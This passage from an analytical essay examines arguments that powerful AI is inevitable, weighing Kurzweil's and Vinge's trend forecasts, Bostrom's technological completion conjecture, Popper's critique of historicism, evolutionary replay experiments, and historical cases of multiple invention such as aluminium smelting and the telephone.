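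There is some evidence that research has, on balance, been getting harder. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which suggests that research productivity has been halving about every thirteen years. At that rate, people have to double their research effort every thirteen years to keep progressing at the same pace.

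Kurzweil's second loop is a possible reply, since a successful technology attracts the extra effort. That could explain why computing kept its pace for a century. The loop can't work forever with human researchers, because the number of people who could become engineers is limited. Eventually machines have to do the research, as Kurzweil and Vinge expected. But if reaching powerful AI requires help from very capable AI, the forecast assumes part of what it is meant to establish.

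Feedback also doesn't ensure that a new technology will be ready when an old one runs out. Five technologies in a row means four successful handovers. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance that a run of successes will continue when one knows nothing else about it. After *n* successes and no failures, the chance of another is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is about 83 percent after four handovers. The chance that the next two both succeed is about 71 percent. Someone who studies the candidates for the next technology should be able to make a better estimate, but the curve contains no information about them.

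Kurzweil said in a 2005 talk that three-dimensional molecular computing and nanotubes would replace transistors, according to a summary by the Long Now Foundation (2005), which promotes long-term thinking. Two decades later, computers still run on silicon transistors, and chipmakers have gained much of their additional performance by running many processors in parallel. Kurzweil could fairly answer that his law requires only that something keep up the pace, and that something did. He also had evidence that the growth is hard to disturb. The summary notes that the dot-com boom and bust of the 1990s did not show up on his curve of online sales in the United States. His computing curve also continued through two world wars and the Depression. This is good evidence that the regularity has held under varied conditions, though all of those conditions occurred in industrial societies that wanted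 faster machines.

Vinge and Kurzweil gave different main causes for the singularity. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge said the fundamental reason for it was that technology would create something smarter than people. This reason explains what happens after superhuman intelligence exists. To argue that it would be created, Vinge relied on the hardware curve and people's desire for competitive advantage.

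Fisher and Severini find that Suleyman treats exponential growth as a property of technology itself in some passages, and in others explains it by demand, falling production costs and the incentives of inventors and chief executives. They accuse him of turning "technology" into a single being that lives out its own fate. The criticism is fair where he writes as if technology wanted to spread, and it also applies to the title of Kelly's book. But demand, costs and incentives are ordinary causes. Anyone can check whether they still operate, and governments can change them with taxes, subsidies and laws. Suleyman's forecast is most believable when he relies on causes like these, but that is also when it gives the least support to the idea that AI will come whatever anyone decides.

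### Who chose the points

The shape of a curve drawn through a set of events depends on which events someone chose to include. Kurzweil's list of evolutionary milestones runs from the first cells, which took billions of years, to the World Wide Web, which took only a few years. But people know far more about recent events than distant ones, and tend to judge them more important. A historian listing the great inventions in 1700 would probably have included several from the seventeenth century that few people would include now, and might well have concluded that progress was accelerating toward 1700.

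Kurzweil answered this objection in his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, by combining fifteen lists of key events compiled by others, including lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The acceleration appeared there too, so he did not invent it by choosing convenient events. But using these lists doesn't remove the bias toward recent events, since modern compilers share it. Fisher and Severini add that much of the book's data came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who interprets the same history as the middle of an S-curve.

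Bostrom raises a similar problem about the choice of technologies. Kurzweil found exponential growth in computing, communications and biotechnology, but progress in many other fields is much slower. Bostrom suggests economic growth as a fairer index, which counts every innovation that makes people more productive and weights it by its economic importance. The world economy has also grown roughly exponentially since the Industrial Revolution, but it takes about twenty years to double, and something that doubles every year grows a millionfold in that time.

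He also mentions Vaclav Smil, a historian of technology, who considers the 1880s the most innovative decade in history. If Smil is right, the overall pace of invention has not risen exponentially since then, even if computers have improved exponentially.

Kurzweil answered, according to the Long Now summary, that "information technology is encompassing everything". Slow industries would start improving at the faster rate as they came to depend on computing. If that were already happening on a large scale, one would expect the world economy to be growing much faster than before. It still grows at around 3 percent a year, close to the rate Bostrom used. Kurzweil's answer may be right, but so far it is a second forecast, not evidence for the first.

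The argument can also mislead if people are free to change what they measure. Adams measured progress by energy use, which stopped doubling every decade. Kurzweil measured it by computing, which was doubling when he wrote. Something is nearly always growing exponentially, so anyone who picks the quantity in hindsight can nearly always find a law of acceleration. Testing such a law requires choosing the measure first and keeping to it.

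Even if computing power is the right measure and keeps growing, it will lead to powerful AI only if more computation leads to more intelligence. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where most participants thought computer hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that a single neuron did far more than people generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge allowed that there might never be a singularity if this last group was right, or if philosophers who denied that machines could think were right. In that case, he expected hardware performance to begin leveling off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of design.

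It didn't level off then, although processor clock speeds largely stopped rising after about 2004. Vinge's forecast therefore passed a test he had set in advance, which most versions of the argument have not done. But the test covered only hardware, and it takes separate evidence to show that better hardware leads to greater intelligence. Since the 2010s researchers have found that AI models generally become more capable when trained with more computation, which makes that link much more plausible than it was in 1993.

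Besides AI, Vinge listed three other routes to superhuman intelligence: networks of computers and their users, close links between computers and people, and biological improvement of the human mind. He saw having several routes as a further reason for confidence. It does support a forecast that some kind of superhuman intelligence will appear, but it gives no extra support to a forecast of powerful AI, because the other routes could succeed while AI failed.

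Suleyman's list of general-purpose technologies contains only ones that somebody invented and many people adopted. It can support the claim that such technologies are hard to contain once they exist, and it is reasonable to apply that claim to the AI systems people already use. But the list leaves out technologies that people expected and that never arrived, so it can't show how often that happens.

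### Jetpacks and supersonic airliners

A forecaster who compares a new case with past ones has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases that count as similar. Kurzweil compares powerful AI with earlier advances in computing. In a 2008 comment quoted in Perone's *The same old historicism, now on AI*, the psychologist Steven Pinker compared it instead with the domed cities, underwater cities, commuter jetpacks, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered cars that futurists promised when he was a child, none of which had arrived. He concluded that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible, and added that processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems".

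The two classes support opposite conclusions, since every handover on Kurzweil's list succeeded and every promise on Pinker's failed. But each man chose his cases already knowing how they had turned out, so neither list gives a fair estimate of how often expected technologies arrive. A fair estimate would require listing forecasts before their outcomes were known and then scoring them.

Forecasters have missed dates for AI before, and a defender of the argument can't easily dismiss that record. Vinge quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist by the end of the twentieth century. Vinge also acknowledged the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years, and gave a range of years for that reason. His range ends in 2030, and Kurzweil's date for AI that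 can do whatever a person can is 2029, so people will soon be able to check both predictions.

Defenders can also point out that Pinker's technologies failed because they offered too little that people couldn't get more cheaply in some other way, not because physics ruled them out. Engineers did build jetpacks, but they flew for only a few minutes, and a nuclear-powered car would have needed very heavy shielding to do what a tank of gasoline already did. AI that could do most intellectual work would be worth far more to its owners than a jetpack is to a commuter, so firms would have strong reasons to pay for it. This is a good reply, but it relies on what people want and can afford, which makes the conclusion depend less on any long-running pattern.

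Supersonic airliners are a more awkward comparison, because people did want to travel faster. Passenger aircraft got faster for half a century, first with propellers and then with jets, and in 1976 the Concorde began carrying passengers at twice the speed of sound. It was loud and expensive to run, and it burned a lot of fuel. Its operators retired it in 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it in regular service. A forecaster charting passenger speeds in 1970 would have had decades of data, a cause still at work and a prototype already flying, but if she had extended the trend, she would still have been wrong about the next fifty years. This is only one case, and faster flight doesn't help engineers design aircraft the way faster computers help them design computers. But it shows that a trend can stop while people still want what it provided.

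### Bostrom's version without the curve

Bostrom's forecast assumes much less than Kurzweil's. Besides his two conditions, continuing trends and feasibility, his 2009 paper makes a more general claim, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively cease.

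The conjecture assumes that research continues, but not that progress is exponential. Research could speed up, slow down or take a strange route. If governments fund one field and neglect another, Bostrom expects better instruments and general understanding to eventually make the neglected technology so easy to develop that even a tiny effort will produce it. He allows that in a rerun of history the Industrial Revolution might have come at another time, or been replaced by a slow trickle of inventions. In his analogy, we can be quite sure that a traveler will have arrived five hours after she sets out, even if nobody can predict where she will be after one hour.

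Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of work would ever achieve it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. He doesn't rule out either. He also notes that obtaining a capability doesn't determine how people will use it, or whether they will, so the conjecture doesn't predict adoption even if it is true.

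This version avoids most of the objections to Kurzweil's. It doesn't rely on a curve, so it doesn't matter who chose the points, and slower growth would not count against it. However, it doesn't predict when AI will arrive. Bostrom asks people who think a technology will never arrive whether they mean that it is impossible or only that it will take a long time, and whether they would still say no if the deadline were 200 years away, or 10,000. Few people can confidently say that AI will not match human beings within 10,000 years, but the answer affects few decisions.

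Fisher and Severini report that Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied instead on surveys of experts, from which he concluded that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by mid-century. They suspect that the experts' answers were influenced by those same arguments. In the more recent of the two surveys they describe, only 31 percent of those invited replied, and about 68 percent of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised. People who attend such conferences are likely to take such forecasts seriously already. That is a good reason to distrust the figures, though Fisher and Severini do not show how different a broader sample's answers would have been.

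Vinge's position is closer to Bostrom's than the contrast between strong and weak forecasters suggests, because both make their prediction conditional on the technology being feasible. Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government in the world understands the threat and is in deadly fear of it. He thought competition made it impossible to stop the research, while Bostrom treated stopping it as a possibility and asked what that would take.

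He answered that a decision to stop would have to be global, so that no country or underground movement could continue, and would have to last for tens of thousands of years. But he was asking what could keep humanity near its present condition permanently, and he counted biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI as separate ways out of it, so any obstacle would have to block them all. Preventing powerful AI would require blocking only AI, and a fifty-year delay wouldn't require a permanent ban.

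## How the two claims differ and what evidence each needs

Someone can think that powerful AI is very likely and also that governments could prevent it. Suppose she puts the chance of a serious worldwide effort to stop it at 5 percent. She thinks powerful AI is 95 percent likely to arrive without such an effort and 10 percent likely with one. Her overall estimate is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10, or about 91 percent. It is high mostly because she doubts that anyone will try very hard to stop powerful AI.

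The pattern claim concerns the overall estimate of 91 percent, while the trajectory claim concerns the 10 percent estimate under a ban. Anyone who makes the trajectory claim has to show that the 10 percent should be almost as high as the 95 percent estimated without a ban. Decades of steady progress in computing support a high overall estimate, but they provide little evidence about what a ban would do, because no worldwide coalition spent those decades trying to stop computers from improving.

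Technological determinism is a third position, though people arguing about AI often use the term for either of the other two.

| | Trajectory claim | Pattern claim | Technological determinism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it is about | Where technology ends up | What to expect next | What drives technology (autonomy thesis) and what technology does to society (effects thesis) |
| How strong it is | Very strong, since it covers every choice open to people | Modest, since it gives a probability that new evidence can change | Varies, from technology as the only cause to technology as an important one |
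| What cause it needs | One that brings every route to the same end | One that still operates, which can be people's own choices | Technology itself as the main cause |
| What role it leaves to choice | People can affect the timing but not the destination | Choices may produce the pattern and could end it | Little over what people invent (autonomy) or over the consequences (effects) |
| What would support it | Determined attempts to prevent a technology that failed, and isolated societies that reached it by different routes | A long record on a measure chosen in advance, a known cause, and similar forecasts that came true | The same order of invention under different governments, and societies that grew alike after adopting the same technology |
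| What would refute it | A lasting refusal of a technology that people could have built and badly wanted | A trend that stops, or a record of similar forecasts that mostly failed | Politics or culture that decides what people invent, and societies that stay different with the same technology |

The autonomy thesis is the closest of these to the trajectory claim, but either can be true without the other. Barnett and colleagues attribute the course of technology partly to economic incentives, which are relations between people, so they could be right about where technology is heading even if it had no logic of its own. Conversely, technology could be out of human control and still have several possible outcomes.

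### Each claim without the other

The pattern claim can be true when the trajectory claim is false, as in a hypothetical country where the price of batteries has fallen by 8 percent a year for twenty years. The price falls because a subsidy pays manufacturers to build better factories, and parliament votes every December on whether to renew it. Both main parties support the subsidy, so a buyer can reasonably expect the price to fall again next year. But the decline has depended on twenty separate votes, any of which could have gone the other way, and the next one could end it.

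Suppose a farming people have used the same tools for a thousand years and have never made a medicine. A fungus begins to kill their children, and the only cure is a substance they can get only by boiling a weed that grows beside every house. Thousands of desperate parents boil whatever they can find, and before long some of them boil the weed. No ruler could have stopped them all. The discovery was practically inevitable, even though the previous thousand years showed no pattern of medical progress from which a forecaster could have predicted it.

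The pattern claim can also be true where the effects thesis is false. In the first half of the twentieth century, electricity spread through both Sweden and the Soviet Union, and an engineer in 1925 could reasonably have predicted that it would keep spreading. She could not have inferred from that prediction whether citizens of either country would be able to vote their government out.

A pattern supports the trajectory claim if people have tried hard to break it and failed. If parliament had abolished the battery subsidy five times and prices had kept falling, the buyer would have reason to think the votes made no difference.

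### Popper on laws and trends

The buyer would be wrong to call the annual 8 percent fall a law. A law describes what happens whenever stated conditions hold, while a trend describes only what has happened so far. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper criticised people for confusing the two. By historicism he meant the belief that history follows laws that people can use to predict its course. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, quotes a passage in which Popper accuses John Stuart Mill and other historicists of treating trends "as if they were unconditional, like laws". Popper accepted that people can explain some trends, but insisted that even these last only while certain conditions hold. He observed that a trend such as population growth might persist for thousands of years and then change within a decade.

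This criticism is compatible with a careful version of the pattern claim. Someone who expects computers to keep improving because chipmakers still profit from better chips has stated a condition others can check. Popper's objection applies if she forgets the condition and simply assumes the trend will continue. Perone, who uses Popper's criticism against forecasts like Kurzweil's, says he objects to the scientific status people claim for the predictions, not to the predictions themselves.

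The trajectory claim is harder to reconcile with Popper because its defenders need conditions that nobody can change, such as the laws of physics. Profits, patents and military budgets depend on what people do, so defenders who cite them have to explain why people could not act differently.

Popper also argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, since anyone who could say exactly what people will discover tomorrow would have discovered it today. Nobody in 1990 could have described the transformer, the neural-network design introduced in 2017 and used in today's language models, without inventing it. But people can expect a capability without knowing how anyone will achieve it. In 1900 some engineers expected powered flight without knowing how a pilot would keep the wings level. Most forecasts of powerful AI are like this. Popper's argument is a good reason to distrust their details,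 and probably their dates, but it doesn't show that people are wrong to expect the capability.

### A hundred reruns from 1900

Imagining history run again helps clarify what each claim implies. Historians do something similar when they ask what would have happened without a particular event. *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning* argues that historians cannot do without such questions, which help them judge how much each factor contributed to a result.

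We can imagine a hundred copies of the world as it was on 1 January 1900, when there were telegraphs and electric light but no electronic computers. The weather is changed very slightly in each copy, and they all run until 2200. Without these changes, the copies might stay identical forever. Powell and Mariscal (2015) point out in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment* that if each state of the world allows only one next state, replaying history from exactly the same start is a trivial exercise.

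If the trajectory claim is true, powerful AI appears in nearly all hundred runs, given enough time. Its prerequisites arrive in roughly the same order: fast switches, then general-purpose computers, then machines that learn. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can cause delays, so the dates could differ by a century or more. The most informative runs are those in which governments ban AI and seriously enforce the ban. If there are fifteen of these, AI should eventually arrive in nearly all of them.

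The pattern claim applies only after the people in a world have a record to extrapolate from, so it doesn't cover how many of the hundred worlds will develop computers. Suppose computing improves steadily for decades in forty of the worlds, from causes that continue to operate. Somebody should then build powerful AI in most of those forty, after roughly the same prerequisites. It should also arrive close to the date a forecaster projected from a curve like Kurzweil's, perhaps within ten or twenty years.

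One claim could therefore hold while the other fails. Suppose computing takes off in only forty of the hundred runs, and AI arrives near the forecast date in 36 of them. Forecasters who extrapolated the pattern would be right 90 percent of the time, but the trajectory claim would be false because only 36 of the hundred runs reached powerful AI. Or suppose AI arrives in 98 of the hundred runs, but at dates scattered between 1970 and 2190, after long stalls and sudden jumps. This would fit the trajectory claim, but people who trusted a curve would usually have been badly wrong about the date.

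Testing technological determinism would require more detail about each world. If the autonomy thesis is right, inventions should come in much the same order under empires, democracies and communes. To test the effects thesis, a researcher would compare only the worlds that have powerful AI. If half of them share its output widely and the other half leave it to a few owners, the thesis is false, no matter how many worlds developed the technology.

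The share of runs of history that reach an outcome is one way to measure how necessary it was. *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (Ben-Menahem, 2009) treats necessity and contingency as degrees of stability, so an outcome is more necessary the less sensitive it is to initial conditions. An event can therefore have ordinary causes and still be highly contingent, for example if it occurs in only three of a hundred runs.

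How stable an outcome looks also depends on how specifically someone describes it. A large European war at some point in the 1910s may have been hard to avoid, but Austria-Hungary could easily have declared war a day earlier or later than 28 July 1914. Similarly, more reruns of history would produce "a machine that matches people at most intellectual work" than "a language model built in California". Barnett and colleagues attach the word "roughly" to every part of their prediction. A looser reading of that word makes the prediction easier to defend but less informative.

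Whether an outcome seems inevitable also depends on the starting date. In *Nature and history*, a study of how historians explain science, Bouterse (2016) considers the view that the content of science depends on events that could have gone otherwise. On that view, he writes, the science of 2065 was much more fixed in 2015 than in 1915, because scientists had passed up many alternatives in between. Someone could likewise believe that powerful AI was not inevitable in 1900 but almost is now.

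### What biologists have learned from replays

Nobody can rerun human history, but biologists have argued for decades about what would happen if evolution ran again, and they have carried out some small replays. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould posed the question in *Wonderful Life* (1989), which discusses the strange animals of the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed from the Cambrian period, about half a billion years ago. Many of these forms died out, and Gould saw no sign that the survivors were better designed. He doubted that anything like human beings would evolve again, even if the history of life were replayed a million times (Blount, Lenski and Losos, *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, 2018).

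Simon Conway Morris, who studied the same fossils, came to nearly the opposite view. In *Evolution*, Conway Morris (2010) argues that evolution is remarkably predictable because separate lineages keep arriving at the same solutions. For example, frogs in Madagascar and Asia have both evolved into burrowers, tree dwellers and inhabitants of fast streams. Madagascar's poisonous frogs have no counterpart in Asia, but they closely resemble the poison-arrow frogs of the American tropics. According to *Ecology drives the degree of convergence*, he compared evolution to a drop of water that follows the path of least resistance and inevitably ends up in the ocean. Barnett and colleagues use almost the same image for technology.

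In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty finds two ideas in Gould's talk of contingency. The first, unpredictability, is that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. The second, causal dependence, is that the outcome depends on where the process started. For instance, whales and fish both live without legs, but whales still have small pelvic bones because their ancestors walked on land.

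Someone who makes the trajectory claim holds that every starting point leads to the same place, so they have to deny both kinds of contingency, at least for the technologies in question. The pattern claim requires only that one outcome is likely from where people are now, even if other starting points would have led elsewhere. In the earlier example, the price of batteries depended completely on parliament's votes, but it was still easy to predict.

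The best-known replay shows how hard it can be to classify a result. Beatty's later essay, *Replaying Life's Tape: No Miracles Required*, describes an experiment in which the biologist Richard Lenski's team started twelve populations from identical *E. coli* and kept them in identical conditions. The bacteria's food included citrate, which this species normally cannot use when oxygen is present. None of the populations could use it after 30,000 generations, but one could by generation 31,500. The team had frozen samples every 500 generations, so they thawed that population's ancestors and let them evolve again. The ability appeared repeatedly, which suggested that earlier chance mutations had made it possible. Blount and colleagues report that none of the other eleven populations had acquired it after more than 65,000 generations.

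Conway Morris accepts that this was a real case of contingency but considers it "of only parochial relevance". Most other microorganisms can use citrate, and *E. coli* in the wild can do so using plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. So a population in a flask can miss an innovation that has appeared many times elsewhere. Similarly, one company may never build powerful AI even though others do. But if humanity as a whole misses it, there is no one else to build it, and one war or treaty could affect every laboratory at once.

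Biologists also have reasons to be careful about what convergence proves. Blount and colleagues conclude that evolution repeats itself surprisingly often in closely related lineages, but less often as their histories diverge. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both extract grubs from dead wood, but woodpeckers use their beaks and the aye-aye uses its fingers. *Approaches to Macroevolution* adds that related animals may converge partly because they share limits on how they can develop. *Anolis* lizards on different Caribbean islands have evolved similar legs and body sizes for similar perches, but their skulls do not fit the same categories, and neither do many mainland species.

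Barnett and colleagues argue that problems often have only one efficient solution, citing the camera-like eyes that evolved separately in vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes squid. But *Approaches to Macroevolution* notes that nobody could mistake a squid's eye for a mammal's, and that such differences affect what can evolve next. The eyes are therefore much better evidence that separate lineages reach roughly the same solution than that they reach exactly the same one. Engineers who read the same journals resemble closely related lineages, so their finding the same solution is weaker evidence of a single route than it would be for societies that had never met.

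The time span also affects the comparison. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* warns that lineages may converge on a good solution in the short term without reaching the best one in the long term. Similarly, the fact that several companies use the same method today doesn't show that technology was always going to arrive at it.

The analogy has a larger gap. Blount and colleagues think human history has no clear equivalent of natural selection, which pushes lineages toward whatever helps them survive and reproduce. The military and economic competition that Dafoe describes may come closest, but governments, unlike lizards, can agree to limit their competition.

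### Two ways to explain an outcome

Beatty contrasts Gould's view of evolution with a marble in a bowl. A marble released anywhere inside the rim will end up at the bottom, and two explanations of why it is there can both be true. One describes the path the marble took. Philosophers call this an actual-sequence explanation. The other, a robust-process explanation, uses gravity and the shape of the bowl to show why the marble would also have reached the bottom by many other paths.

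Historians disagree about the First World War in a similar way. An actual-sequence explanation begins with the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 and follows the decisions that led to war. A robust-process explanation relies on rival alliances and military plans that could have started a war over something else. Bouterse points out that someone who believes every event has a sufficient cause can think either that the war might not have happened if the archduke had survived or that it would have come anyway. Determinism in this sense doesn't imply that histories that begin with small differences will converge, or that they will diverge.

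An actual-sequence explanation of AI would mention particular researchers and the fact that chips designed for video games turned out to be good at training neural networks. It would explain how today's systems came about, but it wouldn't show whether similar ones would have appeared without those people or chips. Arguing that they would have requires evidence about other routes, such as whether rival groups were close to the same result and whether other hardware would have worked.

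A defender of the pattern claim has to show only that the present process is likely to continue, whereas a defender of the trajectory claim has to show that people can't prevent the outcome by changing that process. Even if the process would lead to the same outcome from any starting point, people might still be able to change it, for example if competing countries agreed to restrain AI.

A defender might answer that such an agreement isn't a real option, because the incentives against it are too strong. Bouterse counts an alternative as historically possible if nothing that historians know about the circumstances rules it out. By that standard, a defender who calls a worldwide agreement impossible has to point to the facts that exclude it. If she calls it impossible just because it would stop AI, she has made the trajectory claim true by definition.

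### Whether one decision can redirect history

One critic of the Mechanize essay argues that its evidence supports convergence, meaning that different histories lead to similar technologies, but doesn't establish determinism. The critic is right, but the trajectory claim needs only convergence, so this is an objection to the word "determinism" and doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

The critic's stronger objection is that a few people and moments have enormous influence. On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, the critic argues, a nuclear war would probably have ended advanced civilisation. The critic adds that many such moments should, over time, make technological histories diverge.

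The episode is less decisive than this account suggests. Petrov could not launch anything himself. His superiors would have had to decide whether to launch, and they could have checked with ground radar, which would have found no missiles. But a false report of an attack during such a tense year could have raised the risk of war.

Many chance events don't always make histories diverge, either, because their effects can nearly cancel out. Suppose ten laboratories are trying to build the same device, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of succeeding in any year. A single laboratory would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding within ten years. The chance that all ten fail for ten years is about 1 in 38,000. If one director loses interest and closes her laboratory, the chance of total failure is still only about 1 in 13,000.

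That calculation assumes that the laboratories succeed or fail independently. A nuclear war would have stopped most of them together, which is why Petrov's decision mattered in a way that one director's would not. An enforced worldwide ban would also stop most of them together. The number of independent efforts a decision would affect is therefore a better guide to whether it could redirect technology than the importance of the person making it.

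The unrestricted trajectory claim is false if a war could have permanently prevented powerful AI, because people could then have made a choice that changed where technology led. *Human agency at stake*, a reply to this critic, avoids the problem by making an exception for a worldwide catastrophe. The exception is reasonable, but it makes the claim conditional. A defender can then fairly say that the Petrov case shows only how people might lose advanced technology altogether, and that nobody would choose nuclear war to avoid AI. A society that deliberately gave up a very useful technology and otherwise prospered would be a more damaging counterexample.

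The possibility of a civilisation-ending war is less of a problem for the pattern claim than for technological determinism, because the pattern claim already assumes that nothing will break the pattern. It does make the pattern less likely to continue. If the chance of such a war were half a percent a year, the chance of avoiding one would be about 90 percent over twenty years and 61 percent over a century. That risk would somewhat weaken a forecast of AI within twenty years, and would weaken a forecast of AI within a century much more.

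Near misses also affect how people should read the historical record. If some of the hundred reruns had ended in nuclear war in 1983, nobody in those worlds would now be drawing graphs of computing power. People can study an unbroken trend only in worlds where no disaster has left them unable to do so. A smooth curve is therefore weaker evidence against rare disasters than it looks, though it is still good evidence about ordinary setbacks, such as recessions.

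The critic also cites the printing press. Chinese printers used movable type centuries before Johannes Gutenberg did in Europe, but it had much less effect in China, partly because Chinese writing uses thousands of characters. *Human agency at stake* takes the later European invention as evidence that people were bound to converge on the technology, and says only the delay was contingent. The critic and the paper could both be right. The case gives some support to the convergence of inventions, but it counts against the effects thesis, since the same basic technique had very different results in two societies.

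In another of the critic's examples, the Catholic Church weakened extended families in medieval Europe, which led people to form universities and other voluntary associations and eventually helped produce modern science. If this is right, many reruns of history from the year 500 might never have had a scientific revolution. But the example tells us little about reruns from 1900, when universities and laboratories already existed. *Human agency at stake* answers that people would have reached modern science another way, because they needed accurate knowledge to survive and prosper. But people had needed such knowledge for thousands of years without developing modern science, so the need alone doesn't show that they would have done so, or when.

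People's ability to make collective decisions could also change. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that Barnett and colleagues ignore this possibility. He grants that humanity isn't very coordinated now, but he sees a trend toward large-scale intentional action and argues that a civilisation capable of it could choose its path through the tech tree. This objection uses a pattern claim against the trajectory claim, so it needs the same kind of evidence as other pattern claims. The eradication of smallpox would support it, while the collapse of most nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia would count against it.

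## Repeated invention and isolated societies

Nobody can rerun history from 1900, but people have often made the same invention without knowing of each other's work, which historians call multiple discovery. People in the Americas and the Old World also spent more than ten thousand years developing their technologies almost entirely apart. Barnett and colleagues rely on both facts when they argue that people discover the tech tree rather than design it. Heilbroner cited simultaneous inventions to support his claim that technology follows a single path but didn't count them, though other researchers have.

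### Aluminium and the telephone

Aluminium is common in the earth's crust, but it was a luxury metal until the 1880s because it binds so tightly to oxygen. An electric current can separate the two if the aluminium oxide is liquid, but the oxide melts at about 2,000°C. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each solved this problem by dissolving the oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral that melts at about half that temperature, and passing a current through the mixture. Hall made his first beads of metal in February, Héroult applied for a French patent in April, and neither knew of the other's work. Smelters around the world still use their process.

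The two men worked far apart, but both had links to earlier research on aluminium. Hall's chemistry professor had studied at Göttingen, where Friedrich Wöhler, one of the first people to isolate the metal, was still teaching. Héroult had read a book on aluminium by Henri Sainte-Claire Deville, who had developed the earlier chemical method of making it. Dynamos had also recently made electricity cheap enough for heavy industry, so anyone who solved the problem could expect to profit.

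The telephone is a less tidy case. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, which was a notice that an inventor was still working on something he meant to patent. The clerks recorded Bell's application as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's caveat as the thirty-ninth. Western Union acquired Gray's rights and fought Bell's company until 1879, at a cost of millions of dollars, as Potter (2025) recounts in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*

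Bell and Gray both came to the telephone from the same commercial problem, which was how to send several telegraph messages over one wire at once. Each was trying to do it with musical tones. Their work may also not have been fully independent. Bell first transmitted clear speech a few days after receiving his patent, using a liquid transmitter much like the one in Gray's caveat. A patent examiner later claimed to have shown Gray's papers to Bell, but Bell denied it, and the examiner's sworn statements contradicted each other. Potter was unsure whether to count Gray's work as a serious attempt to build a telephone or only as a description of one.

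### Counting the cases

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 multiple discoveries in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* They said they took the cases from histories of science and invention, whereas Kelly describes them combing through scientists' letters and notebooks. They warned that historians disputed many of the cases. Their list includes nine claimants for the telescope, among them Galileo, who built his after hearing about a Dutch one. They also grouped Gregor Mendel, who presented his experiments on heredity in 1865, with three botanists who reported similar results in 1900.

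Robert Merton, a founder of the sociology of science, analysed about 260 cases of multiple discovery in a 1961 paper. Of these, 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. He also made the bolder claim, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, discoveries made only once need a special explanation. One piece of evidence is that the chemist Henry Cavendish left many findings unpublished, and other people later rediscovered them. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton also pointed to scientists' anxiety about priority, since they would have little reason to hurry if nobody else were close to the same discovery.

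Merton's claim is hard to test case by case. If only one person made a discovery, Merton could say that others would have made it soon but dropped the problem when they heard the news. That must often be true, but it means that no single discovery could count against his claim. Testing it requires measuring how often two or more people make the same discovery independently.

Lawyers also care how often people invent the same thing independently, because patents are supposed to reward people for inventions that society would otherwise have lacked. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012), the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley reviewed the histories of famous inventions, which the earlier lists also covered, and concluded that nearly every one had come from two or more groups working independently at about the same time.

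Duplication is much rarer in ordinary research. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects several estimates of how often it happens. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 percent said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2 percent said it had happened with their current project. If they were halfway through those projects on average, the risk per project was about 2.5 percent. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit their models confidentially before publishing, and these deposits show that separate teams were working on the same protein for 2.9 percent of proteins. The rate for American patents was far lower. Until 2013, the patent office had to hold a special proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention, and it decided only 1,329 of these between 1998 and 2014, which Clancy puts at about 0.02 percent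 of granted applications.

Potter started from important inventions and got a much higher figure. He took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia list and looked for other people who had described, attempted or achieved the same thing. He found some for 105 of them. For 72, or 38 percent of the total, more than one person had succeeded or nearly succeeded. The broader count of 105 includes a 1926 patent for a kind of transistor that its inventor almost certainly could not have built with the materials of the time.

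These results are compatible if people crowd around the problems that look most important. Among the protein structures that Clancy discusses, the most popular group attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. He calculates that if a researcher abandons an idea and somebody else has a 3 percent chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54 percent chance that nobody will have published it after twenty years. With a 10 percent annual chance, that figure falls to 12 percent. Clancy concludes that there is plenty of redundancy in the main advances of science and technology but little in the minor ones. He worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people are looking for them.

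### The inventions nobody made

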